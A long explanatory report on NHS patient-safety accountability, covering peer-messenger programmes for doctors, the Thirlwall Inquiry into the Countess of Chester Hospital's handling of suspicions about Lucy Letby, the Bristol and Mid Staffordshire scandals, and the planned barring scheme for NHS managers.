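Most doctors attract fewer complaints after a peer messenger visits them. Between 2005 and 2009, 178 messengers at 16 American medical centres visited 373 doctors with high PARS scores. Scores improved by at least 15% for 64% of the doctors, stayed about the same for 19% and got worse for 17%. At Sanford, 60% of the 124 doctors improved substantially, 33% did not and 7% left. Pichert and colleagues estimated that Sanford saved more than $4 in malpractice costs for every $1 it spent on PARS, but they assumed that a quarter of the total savings came from PARS.

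For CORS, Webb and colleagues reported that 12 of the 17 doctors they had followed for long enough (71%) had no further reports in the year after an awareness meeting. None of these results included a comparison group of similar doctors who received no message.

Without a comparison group, a hospital can easily mistake luck for improvement. Suppose 100 doctors each receive an average of one report every two years, at random times, and their behavior never changes. Over three years, about 19 of them will have three or more reports by chance. Those 19 will have about 66 reports in total, or 22 a year. In the following year, with no message from anyone, they will receive only about ten, and about 12 of the 19 will have none. A hospital that had spoken to all 19 would see their reports fall by more than half and might well credit the conversations.

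This is regression to the mean. People selected for an unusually bad record have usually also been unlucky, and their luck tends to return to normal. PARS could have the same problem because its formula gives the most weight to the latest year, so one bad year can push a doctor over the threshold.

Vanderbilt's messages may still have worked. The doctors it flagged averaged more than four reports each, and reporting across the hospital was rising, so a year without reports was probably less likely to happen by chance than in the example. But 12 out of 17 is too close to 12 out of 19 to show whether the messages helped. A hospital could find out by randomly choosing which flagged doctors to speak to immediately and which to speak to a year later, then comparing the two groups.

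### The Ethos programme in Australia

St Vincent's Health Australia adapted the Vanderbilt model in 2017 and introduced it at eight hospitals under the name Ethos. It differs from the original in three main ways. It covers all staff, including cleaners and office workers. It trains them to speak up at the time and to use the online system as a fallback. Staff can also use the system to praise colleagues, which they did in almost half of 2,504 messages.

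For *Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours* (2024), Westbrook, Urwin and colleagues surveyed staff at five of the hospitals in 2018 and again about three years later. The survey asked everyone how colleagues had treated them, which avoids the problem of regression to the mean in individual doctors. The share who experienced incivility or bullying at least weekly fell from 41.7% to 35.5%. The share who had experienced extreme behaviour in the past year, such as assault or unwanted touching, fell from 14.6% to 10.0%.

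It is hard to know how much of this was due to Ethos, because there was no comparison group and the COVID-19 pandemic began between the surveys. The response rate also fell from 31% to 17%, and the number of doctors who answered fell from 302 to 75. Incivility fell significantly only for non-clinical staff and for managers and administrators, some of whom may have been working from home. The changes for nurses and doctors were small enough to be due to chance. Westbrook and colleagues argued that the pandemic should have made behaviour worse, which would mean the survey understated the benefit. They may be right, but 64% of respondents said the pandemic had made no difference to behaviour.

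Few respondents had received criticism through the system. Of the 1,168 who knew about Ethos, about 9% had received a message, and most of those messages were praise. If the programme reduced bullying, it probably did so mainly through training and by changing what staff thought the hospital would tolerate. A newer paper, *A 360‐Degree View of Unprofessional Behaviours Between Nurses* (Bagot, McMullan and colleagues, 2026), reanalyses data from the same evaluation to describe nurses' experiences, so it does not supply the missing comparison group.

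### Unfair reports and low trust

Some doctors at Vanderbilt responded to reports about them by saying that nurses were ganging up on them. Webb and colleagues found no sign of this, or of anyone who filed reports habitually. Staff at the Vanderbilt centre check reports for signs of bad faith or retaliation. But nobody investigates the facts of an ordinary report, so a plausible fabrication would be hard to detect, and the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

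The main protection is that one report leads only to a conversation. Messengers can also decline to deliver a report, and some did so because it was inconsistent, petty or vague, or because the hospital was already fixing an underlying fault. They can use this discretion to filter out poor reports, but also to protect their friends. Vanderbilt therefore monitors whether clinicians attract more reports after one about them goes undelivered. Sanford's data go through six quality checks at Vanderbilt, and the messenger and committee leaders must then agree that the doctor stands out. Vanderbilt advises hospitals not to choose a messenger who is a close friend of the doctor, has a poor history with them or competes with them for patients.

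Vanderbilt also treats a cluster of high scores in one department as a possible sign of a fault in the system or the team. A badly staffed clinic, for example, could lead to complaints against every doctor who works there.

Both programmes can hide the reporter's identity from the person reported. CORS removes names from the reports, and its leaders discourage doctors from finding out who reported them, even to apologise, because the reporter might feel threatened. Ethos lets staff submit messages anonymously, according to *Retrospective analysis of factors influencing the implementation of a program*. Hiding the reporter's identity makes it harder for the accused to clear up a misunderstanding. The argument for doing so is that the people behaving badly usually have more power. For 23 of the 26 behaviours in the Ethos survey, the perpetrator was more senior than the victim in most instances.

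Even so, many staff doubt that the system works. Among respondents who knew about Ethos, 30% considered it at least slightly effective, 26% considered it ineffective, and 37% were unsure. At Vanderbilt, reports increased after messengers began sharing them, which Webb and colleagues took as a sign of confidence. As with reports of medical errors, an increase could also mean that there was more to report.

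Peer messaging could also harm clinicians who raise safety concerns. A doctor who keeps challenging managers about short staffing may come across as disrespectful and be reported. Three reports would lead to an awareness meeting, and a fourth could lead to a written plan that includes a psychological evaluation. Vanderbilt treats retaliation against someone who files a CORS report as egregious misconduct, and it acted on two cases of retaliation by doctors. That rule offers less protection to a doctor who raised a concern through another channel and was then reported. Before any guided intervention, a hospital could ask someone outside the doctor's chain of command to check whether the doctor had recently raised a safety concern and, if so, to investigate the reports.

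## Hospital managers who ignore clinicians' safety concerns

Managers who don't want to hear a safety concern can treat the doctor who raises it as the problem. The best-known recent example is the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, where consultants came to suspect in 2015 and 2016 that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was deliberately harming newborn babies. Letby stayed on the neonatal unit for about a year after a consultant first noticed that she had been on duty when babies died, and police did not start investigating until May 2017.

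*A ‘total failure of safeguarding’* (Scorer) reports that a jury convicted Letby of seven counts of murder and seven of attempted murder in 2023, and that another jury convicted her of one more attempted murder in 2024. In September 2023, after the first trial, the government set up a public inquiry under Lady Justice Thirlwall, a senior judge. *Thirlwall Inquiry* (Lowden, 2026) reports that the inquiry heard from more than 130 witnesses and made 17 recommendations. Thirlwall published her findings on 15 September 2026.

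The inquiry did not re-examine Letby's convictions. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), the Health Secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Thirlwall had been clear that doing so was not part of Thirlwall's role. The Court of Appeal has refused Letby permission to appeal. In September 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to that court, was still considering her case. An international panel of 14 specialists announced in February 2025 that it had found no medical evidence of murder, and blamed natural causes or poor care. According to Private Eye's *lucy letby 18*, seven experts had offered to testify under oath.

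If the convictions were overturned, Thirlwall's conclusion that earlier action would have saved some babies would lose its main support. Her conclusion that the hospital should have called the police much earlier would largely stand, because it depends on what the consultants suspected at the time. An early police investigation might have caught a murderer, or might have cleared a nurse and led the hospital to look for another cause. Even Private Eye, which doubts the convictions, says that anyone who truly suspects a colleague of murdering babies must tell the police immediately.

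### What the consultants reported and how the hospital responded

Most of the details in this table come from evidence at the trials and the inquiry's hearings.

| Date | What happened or what doctors reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2015 | Three babies die within two weeks and another collapses. Stephen Brearey, the unit's lead consultant, notices that Letby was on duty each time | Brearey discusses the deaths with the ward manager and the director of nursing. Letby stays on the unit |
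| August 2015 | A laboratory reports an abnormal insulin result for a baby known as Child F | Nobody follows it up |
| October 2015 | After another death, Brearey raises Letby's presence again | The ward manager lists the staff on duty at each death, but considers the link a coincidence |
| February 2016 | Brearey reviews the deaths with a specialist from another hospital and asks to meet the medical director and the director of nursing | They meet him in May. Letby now works day shifts, but still on the unit |
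| 24 June 2016 | A triplet dies, a day after one of his brothers. Brearey phones the manager on call and asks her to keep Letby off the unit | The manager refuses. Letby works the next day |
| July 2016 | Consultants tell executives that they suspect deliberate harm | The board accepts the executives' plans at an extraordinary meeting. The unit stops taking the most premature babies, and the hospital moves Letby to an office job |
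| September 2016 | Consultants describe their suspicions to reviewers from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health | The executives have asked the college to review the unit, not to investigate a suspected crime. Letby files a grievance |
| January 2017 | Consultants still want someone to investigate the deaths | The chief executive tells them to apologise to Letby, and they later do so in writing |
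| May 2017 | Consultants have continued to press for a police investigation | The hospital brings in the police, who start an investigation |

Parents knew little of this. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's summary of the inquiry's findings, the hospital repeatedly failed to give parents information they had a right to, did not ask their consent before sharing information with outside experts, and did not keep them up to date with investigations. Thirlwall called it reprehensible that parents had spent years uninformed.

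### Where the concern stopped

The first delay was among the clinicians. In the NHS, safeguarding means protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse, and can involve social services or the police. *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) reports Thirlwall's finding that nobody at the hospital had understood that safeguarding action "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt". That includes the consultants, who spent months looking for firmer evidence and trying to persuade managers when they could have phoned the police themselves.

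They may also have missed evidence in a blood test. The body releases C-peptide when it makes its own insulin, so a high insulin level with little C-peptide suggests that somebody gave the patient insulin. Child F's blood showed this pattern in August 2015. Family Group 2 and 3 (2025), representing some of the parents, told the inquiry that this was a clear opportunity to detect the crimes and prevent more. Some scientists dispute how reliable the test was, but the unexplained result needed urgent follow-up whether or not anyone suspected a crime.

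Ham (2026) writes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the inquiry criticised the chief executive, medical director and director of nursing for obstructing a police investigation and protecting the hospital's reputation. Thirlwall described part of the effort to avoid calling the police as "an exercise in spin". The Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust (2025) accepted its own failings in its closing submission but suggested that others had failed too, and it devoted a section to answering its former executives. The police are investigating possible corporate manslaughter by the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers.

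The board could have overruled the executives. Ham writes that one non-executive director (a part-time board member from outside the hospital's management) told the director of nursing that Letby might endanger patients even if she worked under supervision. Other members sided with the chair, who thought the executives were doing enough and the hospital did not yet need the police. The board did not change its view until May 2017.

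Outside bodies did not correct the mistake. The Care Quality Commission inspected the hospital in February 2016, but the inquiry found that the Commission had failed to consider the data and ask the right questions. It also found that the Royal College should have realised the matter needed to go to the police as soon as the hospital engaged it.

### How a suspicion became a dispute between colleagues

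The consultants asked whether someone was harming babies. Over the following months, the hospital replaced that question with less disturbing ones.

In the summer of 2016, managers reasonably asked why the unit's death rate had risen, so they invited the Royal College to examine the service. A review of that kind looks at staffing, leadership and equipment, and it will find shortcomings in almost any busy unit. Those shortcomings can look like an explanation for the deaths, even though nobody has investigated each death closely enough to tell. The college's reviewers themselves recommended a detailed examination of the individual cases.

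Letby's grievance raised the separate question of whether the consultants had treated her fairly. A grievance procedure is a poor way to test a suspicion of murder. The consultants had no proof, so their suspicion looked like mistreatment of a nurse, and they were unlikely to get proof while the hospital kept the police away.

By early 2017 the hospital was largely dealing with a broken relationship, which is usually addressed through mediation and an apology. At a March 2025 hearing of the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a lawyer for the senior managers said they accepted that their relationship with the consultants had broken down in late 2016 and early 2017. The lawyer quoted the medical director, Ian Harvey, who had called the breakdown in communication "one of the greatest regrets of my career". His regret may be sincere, but better communication would not have established how the babies died.

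Systems thinking makes this kind of substitution easier because it teaches managers to distrust explanations that begin with one person. That is usually good advice, as in Leape's example of a nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient, where looking past the nurse leads to a useful fix, the bar code. But if someone is harming patients deliberately, looking past them leaves them at work. Managers at Chester could not know which kind of case they had. Since a hospital can review its staffing and call the police on the same day, their mistake was to pursue only the possibility that did not involve the police.

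HSSIB, England's safety investigation body, draws a different lesson from the case. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, wants more skilled investigators looking for systemic causes (Taylor, 2026, *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report*). She cites the inquiry's remark that the hospital might have avoided some errors if its staff had been properly trained to investigate. Such training could well have led someone to follow up the insulin result. But HSSIB's witness told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) in January 2025 that HSSIB does not investigate suspected deliberate harm, although its staff escalate any concerns about criminality they come across. Hospital investigators also need a way to escalate such concerns from a learning review.

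### The inquiry's criticism of no-blame culture

Lowden lists the NHS's "no blame" culture among the failings that Thirlwall identified beyond Chester, along with weaknesses in employment contracts and regulation. On the law firm Bevan Brittan's narrow reading of this criticism, Thirlwall is concerned that some organisations have become so intent on avoiding blame and finding a system failure that they hesitate to hold individuals to account. On this reading, she does not want hospitals to go back to punishing honest mistakes. Thirlwall also observed that decades of discussion about openness and learning had not prevented repeated failures.

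The events at Chester support this criticism only in part. Executives were reluctant to act against one nurse, but staff who raised concerns could still face blame. According to Switalskis, a law firm, nurses felt unable to take concerns to senior leaders for fear of repercussions, and doctors who had discussed the deaths faced threats of disciplinary action. A no-blame culture exists to protect people who report problems, and these people had little protection. Much of the delay is also explained by the executives' concern for the hospital's reputation, which would have existed under any policy on blame.

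No-blame culture never covered deliberate harm, and the first question in Reason's decision tree is about intent. But managers rarely know whether harm was intended. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, they waited for proof of intent before taking steps that might have provided that proof.

NHS England's *Being fair* tool could cause a similar delay, because it requires a review of the whole system first. This order protects a nurse who has made a drug error, but if colleagues suspect a nurse of poisoning patients, that nurse stays on the ward during the review unless somebody separately starts safeguarding procedures.

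In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37*, Thirlwall starts from patients rather than from blame. She describes a hospital's core purpose as diagnosing and treating patients and caring for them with kindness and respect, and says that keeping them safe is fundamental. In her view, senior managers exist to make sure this happens. She notes that the Countess's annual reports strongly emphasised finance.

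### The Suspicion of Deliberate Harm Protocol

Thirlwall's main remedy is Recommendation 9, which she sets out in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*. NHS England would have until 31 March 2027 to produce a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a healthcare professional may have deliberately harmed a patient. Its rules include the following:

1. It is irrelevant whether the manager believes the concern, or whether the person raising it is sure.
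2. The manager must act immediately on any concern that someone raises in good faith.
3. The manager may take no further action only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and must record that judgement.
4. While an investigation is pending, the manager should protect patients, probably by moving the suspected person first.

Under these rules, the manager who took Brearey's call on 24 June 2016 would have had to act that evening, whatever she thought of Letby. Recommendation 4 would help enforce the protocol by adding a duty to follow it to every NHS hospital employment contract by March 2027. An executive who failed to act on a suspicion could then be dismissed for breach of contract, so the stricter accountability falls largely on the person who receives the warning.

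The low threshold will catch innocent people. Suppose that 4,000 neonatal nurses each work a quarter of their unit's shifts, and that every unit has five unexpected deaths at random times. Each nurse has about a one in 1,000 chance of being on duty for all five, so about four nurses would be there every time by chance. Their colleagues might sincerely suspect them, in which case the good-faith test would not protect them.

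Mistaken suspicion can seriously harm the person accused. A Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life imprisonment in 2003 for murdering patients, partly because she had been present at so many deaths. Another court acquitted her in 2010, after experts had discredited the statistical evidence and found natural explanations for deaths. In 2011 police investigating insulin poisonings at Stepping Hill Hospital in Stockport arrested a nurse, Rebecca Leighton, who spent six weeks in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. But the hospital had been right to call the police. In 2015 a jury convicted another of its nurses, Victorino Chua, of murdering two patients.

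Temporarily moving a staff member away from patients does far less damage than an arrest, and it is a small harm if the alternative might be another death. But it is only fair if managers keep the move confidential and someone investigates quickly. The Countess of Chester Hospital kept the nurse Lucy Letby in an office job for about ten months without telling the police, which helped neither her nor the parents.

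Another of Thirlwall's proposals could bring in outsiders without anyone having to accuse a colleague. When a child dies suddenly and unexpectedly in England, health services, the police and social services are supposed to examine the death together. Under Recommendation 8, NHS England would tell hospitals that this process also applies to babies who have never left hospital. If the Countess had used it in June 2015, the police would have heard about the first deaths within days, although they might have found nothing suspicious.

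Under Recommendations 6 and 7, boards would monitor every death of a baby or child, and each hospital with a neonatal unit would name someone to check national data on deaths. This should reveal clusters sooner, but a cluster is weak evidence of a crime. A unit that averages 2.5 deaths a year will, by chance, have eight or more in about one year out of 235. Among 150 such units, this would happen about once every 18 months. After an alert, the hospital should therefore examine the deaths before anyone looks for a culprit.

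### Stephen Bolsin's warnings in Bristol

The NHS had previously ignored a doctor's warnings about babies dying. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988 and noticed that heart operations on children took unusually long and too many of the children died. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, and later said a senior surgeon had rebuked him for it. He spent years collecting figures with a colleague, and in 1994 he told an official at the Department of Health about his concerns. In January 1995 the hospital went ahead with an operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday, although Bolsin had objected at a meeting the night before. The boy died, and the hospital finally commissioned an outside review.

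Bolsin moved to Australia in 1996. Two years later the General Medical Council found two surgeons and Roylance, who was also a doctor, guilty of serious professional misconduct. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit.

The managers in the two hospitals made opposite mistakes. Roylance left the problem with the surgeons whose results were in question because, he said in his defence, a chief executive could not interfere in consultants' clinical decisions. Executives at the Countess were willing to overrule their consultants. In both hospitals, managers had the power to stop the harm but did not find out whether the warning was true.

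Recommendation 9 would not have helped Bolsin, because nobody thought the Bristol surgeons meant to hurt children. A doctor who suspects incompetence still has to persuade a manager, and incompetence is a much more common danger than murder. Bolsin could compare Bristol's death rates with those of other hospitals, whereas the Chester consultants began with a nurse's shift pattern and collapses they could not explain. Publishing surgeons' results, as English heart surgery later did, lets outsiders check a concern like Bolsin's without relying on the hospital.

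### The board's share of responsibility

Kennedy criticised the board in Bristol, and a later inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire criticised the board there. Ham, a health policy specialist who has sat on several NHS boards, finds it strange that Thirlwall did not do the same. The code of governance for NHS trusts gives the board final responsibility for failures in the quality of care. The board members who gave evidence to Thirlwall had discussed the deaths several times, yet she directed most of her criticism at three executives.

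Ham also explains why boards find it hard to challenge executives. A chair typically works three days a week and the other non-executives three or four days a month, and few have clinical expertise. They depend on the executives for information, including about the executives' own mistakes. He wants boards to recruit more members with clinical experience, train them to interpret clinical data and keep asking questions until they get a satisfactory answer. He considers this a higher priority than reforming national regulators.

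He is right that a board does little to check its executives if it accepts their account, but he exaggerates when he writes that the recommendations offer no remedy for failures of governance. Thirlwall would require safeguarding training for every board member, board-level monitoring of children's deaths, and a fixed route for taking worrying data to senior management. The person responsible for neonatal data would report to the board at least every six months, and immediately if the data called for urgent action. At the Countess, these reports could have given the board a source of information besides the executives. They would not have guaranteed a different decision, since one director objected in 2016 without persuading the rest of the board.

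### Whistleblowing law and speaking-up guardians

Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998, the year of the General Medical Council's verdict on Bristol. It protects workers who reveal wrongdoing or danger if they reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. An employer may not dismiss them or treat them badly for it, and those who suffer either can claim compensation through an employment tribunal.

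The law covers how whistleblowers are treated but does not oblige anyone to investigate their concerns. It also works slowly and after the event. About 12% of whistleblowing claims at tribunals succeeded in 2018, according to research for a parliamentary group. That figure leaves out claims that employers settled, some of them probably strong, so it understates how often the law helps. But it would not reassure a doctor deciding whether to risk a career. If the Countess had dismissed its consultants, they might eventually have won some money under the Act, but this would not have brought the police to the hospital any sooner.

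Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom each NHS trust appoints to receive staff concerns and see that someone responds, are meant to help earlier. The role came from a 2015 review by Robert Francis, the lawyer who had led the Mid Staffordshire inquiry. The National Guardian's Office, which supports the guardians, counted about 32,000 cases in the year to March 2024, up from about 25,000 the year before. Fewer than one in five involved patient safety, and about twice as many involved bullying or other bad behaviour. In about 4% of cases, the person said they had suffered for speaking up.

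The growth shows that staff use the guardians, but as with incident reports, it could reflect either greater trust or more problems. It also doesn't show whether managers fixed the problems staff raised. In the 2023 NHS Staff Survey, 62% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. An invitation to speak up has little value for many of those without that confidence, even if they aren't afraid.

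Benneyworth puts more weight on fear. In the statement Taylor quotes, she cites the inquiry's finding that staff at the Countess expected repercussions and discipline for raising safety concerns. She adds that HSSIB still hears of such workplaces across the NHS. Fear explains why nurses kept quiet and consultants hesitated to go over their managers' heads, but it explains less about the behaviour of executives, who had heard the concern many times by summer 2016.

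A guardian has little power over such executives. Guardians usually work for the trust and can pass on a concern but cannot order anyone to act on it. The inquiry recommended that the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which independently investigates complaints about the NHS, continue the functions of the National Guardian's Office. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026), Cooper promised a full response to the recommendations and said that staff who speak up must be protected and taken seriously. The government also plans a barring scheme for senior leaders who fail in their responsibilities, which would give executives a personal reason to listen.

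## Holding NHS executives to account after Mid Staffordshire

The plan to bar failed NHS executives dates back to the scandal at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands. Between 2005 and 2009, staff there left patients in soiled sheets, put food and water out of reach and missed doses of medicine. Receptionists with no medical training made the first assessment of emergency patients. Newspapers reported 400 to 1,200 more deaths than expected, but Robert Francis, who led two inquiries into the hospital, thought it unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from the statistics.

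In his 2010 report, Francis traced much of the neglect to the board of the Mid Staffordshire trust. The board wanted foundation status, which gives a trust more freedom from central government but requires sound finances. In 2006 it set out to save £10 million, and it cut more than 150 posts even though the hospital already had too few nurses. Staff in the emergency department feared for their jobs if patients waited longer than the national target of four hours. In his second report, in 2013, Francis examined why nobody outside the trust had stopped this. He found that regulators and local health authorities had each relied on others to check the quality of care.

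### What Francis and Berwick wanted

Francis warned against looking for scapegoats, but he thought good intentions would not protect patients without enforcement. He wanted prosecutors to be able to charge a hospital that caused death or serious harm by breaching a fundamental standard of care. He also wanted senior managers to follow a common code of conduct, and unfit directors to lose the right to sit on any healthcare board.

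The government had considered regulating managers before. According to a table of past recommendations in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, ministers responding to the Bristol inquiry in 2002 thought it impractical for senior managers to regulate themselves and preferred a code of conduct and tighter contracts. The Professional Standards Authority (2024), which oversees the regulators of the health professions, told another inquiry that the NHS had still not fully implemented Francis's version of the code.

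After the second Francis report, the government asked Don Berwick, an American paediatrician who had served on the committee that wrote *To Err Is Human*, how to make the NHS safer. In his August 2013 review, Berwick told the NHS to abandon blame as a tool and called fear toxic to safety. But he also recommended a new crime of wilful or reckless neglect that would apply to individuals and organisations. In the worst cases, he was willing to see an organisation's leaders removed and disqualified from leading another.

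Francis and Berwick agreed more than their reputations suggest. Both thought that most staff at failing hospitals worked in bad conditions that others had created, and both wanted sanctions for the few people or organisations whose conduct was inexcusable. They differed mainly on how to make ordinary hospitals safer. Francis relied more on standards that a regulator could enforce, and Berwick on training, staffing and listening to patients.

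### The sanctions that followed

| Measure | Who it covers | Trigger | Sanction | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit and proper person requirement (2014) | Directors of trusts and other care providers | Bankruptcy, lack of competence, or a part in serious misconduct or mismanagement, among others | The provider must not appoint or keep the director | No outside body can disqualify anyone under it |
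| Wilful neglect by a care worker (2015) | Paid carers, including managers and directors | Ill-treating or wilfully neglecting a person in their care | Up to five years in prison | Well-known convictions are of hands-on staff |
| Wilful neglect by a care provider (2015) | Organisations | A carer's ill-treatment or wilful neglect, made more likely by grossly bad management | Unlimited fine, and orders to fix or publicise the failure | No well-known conviction of an NHS trust |
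| Prosecution by the Care Quality Commission (current rules from 2015) | Providers, and sometimes their directors | Unsafe care that causes avoidable harm or a significant risk of it | Unlimited fine | A small number of trusts, most of which pleaded guilty |
| Barring scheme (planned) | Board-level directors of NHS bodies and their direct reports | Serious misconduct | A ban from senior NHS management | Not yet in force |

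Parliament created the two neglect offences because the older ones covered only patients who lacked mental capacity or were receiving mental health care. The older offences did not protect a frail but lucid patient left without water at Stafford. Under the new law, prosecutors do not have to prove that the patient was harmed.

The offences are poorly suited to executives, though. The first covers directors only if they had the care of the person who suffered, and chief executives rarely look after patients. The second requires a carer to have committed neglect. If a board cuts so many posts that a nurse has 20 patients and cannot reach them all, the nurse has not wilfully neglected anyone, so the board cannot be guilty either. The law works best when a carer has deliberately mistreated patients and the employer has been careless. In 2023, for instance, a jury convicted a nurse at Blackpool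 Victoria Hospital of ill-treating stroke patients by sedating them to keep them quiet.

### Prosecuting hospitals

The Care Quality Commission has an easier task, because it has to show only that the care was unsafe and that the patient suffered avoidable harm or was put at significant risk of it. The trust has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent this. Since 2015 the Commission has been able to prosecute without first issuing a warning. It can also prosecute a director who agreed to an offence or whose neglect led to it, but in the best-known hospital cases it has charged only the trust.

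A fine on an NHS trust comes from money meant for patients. Courts in England therefore usually reduce the fine substantially if the full amount would damage services, which also weakens the deterrent. Berwick wanted financial penalties only where they would not compromise care. The executives responsible may have left by the time a court imposes the fine. When the Mid Staffordshire trust received its second fine under health and safety law, in December 2015, it no longer ran the hospital.

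Prosecutions are slow as well. The Commission currently must start a case within three years of the offence and within 12 months of having enough evidence. The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement team needs at least nine months to investigate, so a case that reaches the team more than two years and three months after the incident may run out of time. The Health Bill, which was in the House of Lords in late October 2026, would extend the three years to five. That should help families whose cases are complex, but an even later penalty gives current managers less reason to change.

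The Bill originally also moved HSSIB, whose investigators don't assign blame, into the Commission. The department promised that the Commission's inspectors and prosecutors would not see what witnesses had told these investigators. But staff would have had to trust the Commission to keep that information separate, even though it might prosecute their employer. In October 2026 the department revised its *Health Bill* fact sheet and now plans to preserve HSSIB's current status.

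### Why the fitness test was weak

The fit and proper person requirement was supposed to satisfy Francis's demand for disqualification. In January 2014 the government promised that the Care Quality Commission would be able to bar unfit directors, and that it would legislate if this "robust" method did not work. Tom Kark, a barrister who had been counsel to the second Francis inquiry, reviewed the requirement for ministers in 2018 and published his findings in February 2019. Kark (2024) told the Thirlwall Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Tom Kark KC* that the regulations never set up a barring scheme.

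Each trust instead tests its own directors, and the Commission later checks, during an inspection, whether the trust followed a proper process. The Commission regulates organisations and has no direct power over individual NHS directors. According to Kark, it never asked for any. If a trust gets the test wrong, the most the Commission can do is put the whole trust into special measures, a form of close outside supervision. This arrangement is clearly weak when the board itself is the problem, because the people judging whether a director is fit may have taken part in the same decisions.

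Parts of the test were also hard to apply. It requires directors to have the necessary competence, but in 2018 nobody had defined what that competence was. It also excludes anyone "privy to" serious mismanagement, a phrase so broad that nobody Kark's team interviewed knew how to use it. Read literally, the phrase could exclude a director who discovered mismanagement and tried to stop it.

The test was least effective against what NHS staff called the revolving door. A typical case began with complaints about a director. The trust wanted the director gone quickly, but a full disciplinary process could take months and end in a tribunal. So the two sides signed a settlement with a payment, a confidentiality clause and an agreed reference, and the investigation stopped without a finding. The next employer ran its checks and found nothing wrong. If another trust seemed too risky, the director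 could move to a body that commissioned or supervised hospitals, where the test did not apply.

Each step could be sensible for the people who took it. Francis accepted that the Mid Staffordshire trust might have had good business reasons for the way its chair and chief executive left, but wrote that "the public demand for accountability was left unsatisfied". The main burden fell on patients and staff at the next organisation, who had no part in the settlement.

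The system also treated directors unequally. A doctor or nurse on a board can lose their professional registration for serious misconduct, but a director with a background in finance has no such registration. In the Bristol case, the General Medical Council could act against the chief executive, John Roylance, only because he was a doctor.

Kark made seven recommendations, including defined competencies, a central database of directors, and honest references that a settlement could not override. The fifth was to create a small independent body that could investigate directors and disqualify them for serious misconduct, either temporarily or for life. He modelled it on the agency that bans teachers in England, which leaves lesser matters to schools. The government accepted five of the seven recommendations but did not accept this one.

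NHS England did not introduce a new framework for the test until 2023. References must now mention serious complaints and disciplinary cases, even unfinished ones. Kark thought this useful but doubted that, without legislation, it could override a legal settlement. Trusts did not have to collect information from before the framework began, so a director who left quietly before then may still have a clean record. Kark expected well-run trusts to follow the guidance easily and badly run ones to treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

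### The proposed barring scheme

Letby's convictions in 2023 led ministers to reconsider Kark's fifth recommendation, and Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate NHS managers. The government set out its plan in July 2025 in *Leading the NHS*, its response to a public consultation. Of the respondents, 92% supported regulation, as did 79% of the managers among them. Respondents chose to take part, and more than half were non-managerial staff, so these figures do not represent the workforce.

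The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which already regulates paramedics and physiotherapists, would run the scheme. It would investigate serious complaints about managers and put a manager on a barred list if it upheld the complaint. Serious misconduct could include crime, dishonesty, deliberate bullying and harassment. A barred manager would need a right of appeal to an independent court, usually the High Court, because a ban interferes with the right to earn a living.

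The government preferred a barred list to a full register like the one for doctors, partly because managers have no common qualification to check. A list is also cheap, at £5 million to £10 million to set up. Running it would cost at most £2.75 million a year, or £110 per manager, if it covered about 25,000 managers. The planned scope, directors and their direct reports, is smaller. Many respondents wanted a new body independent of the existing regulators to run the scheme, but that would have added more than £10 million.

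Several gaps remain:

- The scheme would at first cover only NHS bodies. Kark wanted to deny NHS contracts to private providers whose directors failed the test, but under the government's plan a barred executive could apparently still run a private hospital that treats NHS patients.
- Managers at NHS England were originally in scope. The government is abolishing that organisation and moving its functions into the health department, so they no longer are.
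- The HCPC might have to choose between a ban and no action at all. Organisations asked for suspensions, warnings and conditions, which the government said it would consider.
- A doctor barred as an executive might still be able to practise as a doctor.

The scheme's most important limit is that it targets misconduct rather than failure. In *NHS Management* (2026), Hansard's record of House of Commons questions that April, the MP David Davis complained that the NHS had removed the chief executive of two trusts ranked among the worst in England and then made him its turnaround manager for Yorkshire. The minister, Karin Smyth, would not discuss an individual case, but said the scheme would stop leaders who cover up poor performance or silence whistleblowers from moving to other leadership roles. Davis had described poor management, which is not misconduct, so the scheme would probably not have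 prevented the appointment unless there was also a cover-up.

Executives like those at the Countess of Chester Hospital would be harder to judge. The HCPC would have to decide, often years later and from incomplete minutes, whether an executive had shown bad judgement by ignoring a warning they believed was wrong, or had dishonestly misled the board about it. Kark declined to say whether a regulator would have changed how managers behaved at the Countess of Chester.

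### What is before Parliament

The government plans to create the scheme through an order, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament can approve or reject, rather than through the Health Bill. The fact sheet *Health and Care Bill* describes the orders under section 60 of the Health Act 1999 that governments normally use to change the regulation of health professions. The steps planned for managers fit that procedure. Officials draft the order and consult on it for three months. Both houses then debate it, and if they approve it, the King makes it in Council.

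The government promised the legislation "when parliamentary time allows" (*Regulation of NHS Managers*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Under the published timetable, the debates were expected in the second half of 2026, and regulation was expected to start within a year of the order. On 15 September 2026, the day Thirlwall reported, the Department of Health and Social Care still described the scheme as "plans". Even if the government keeps to its timetable, the HCPC might not bar anyone until late 2027, more than 14 years after Francis proposed disqualification.

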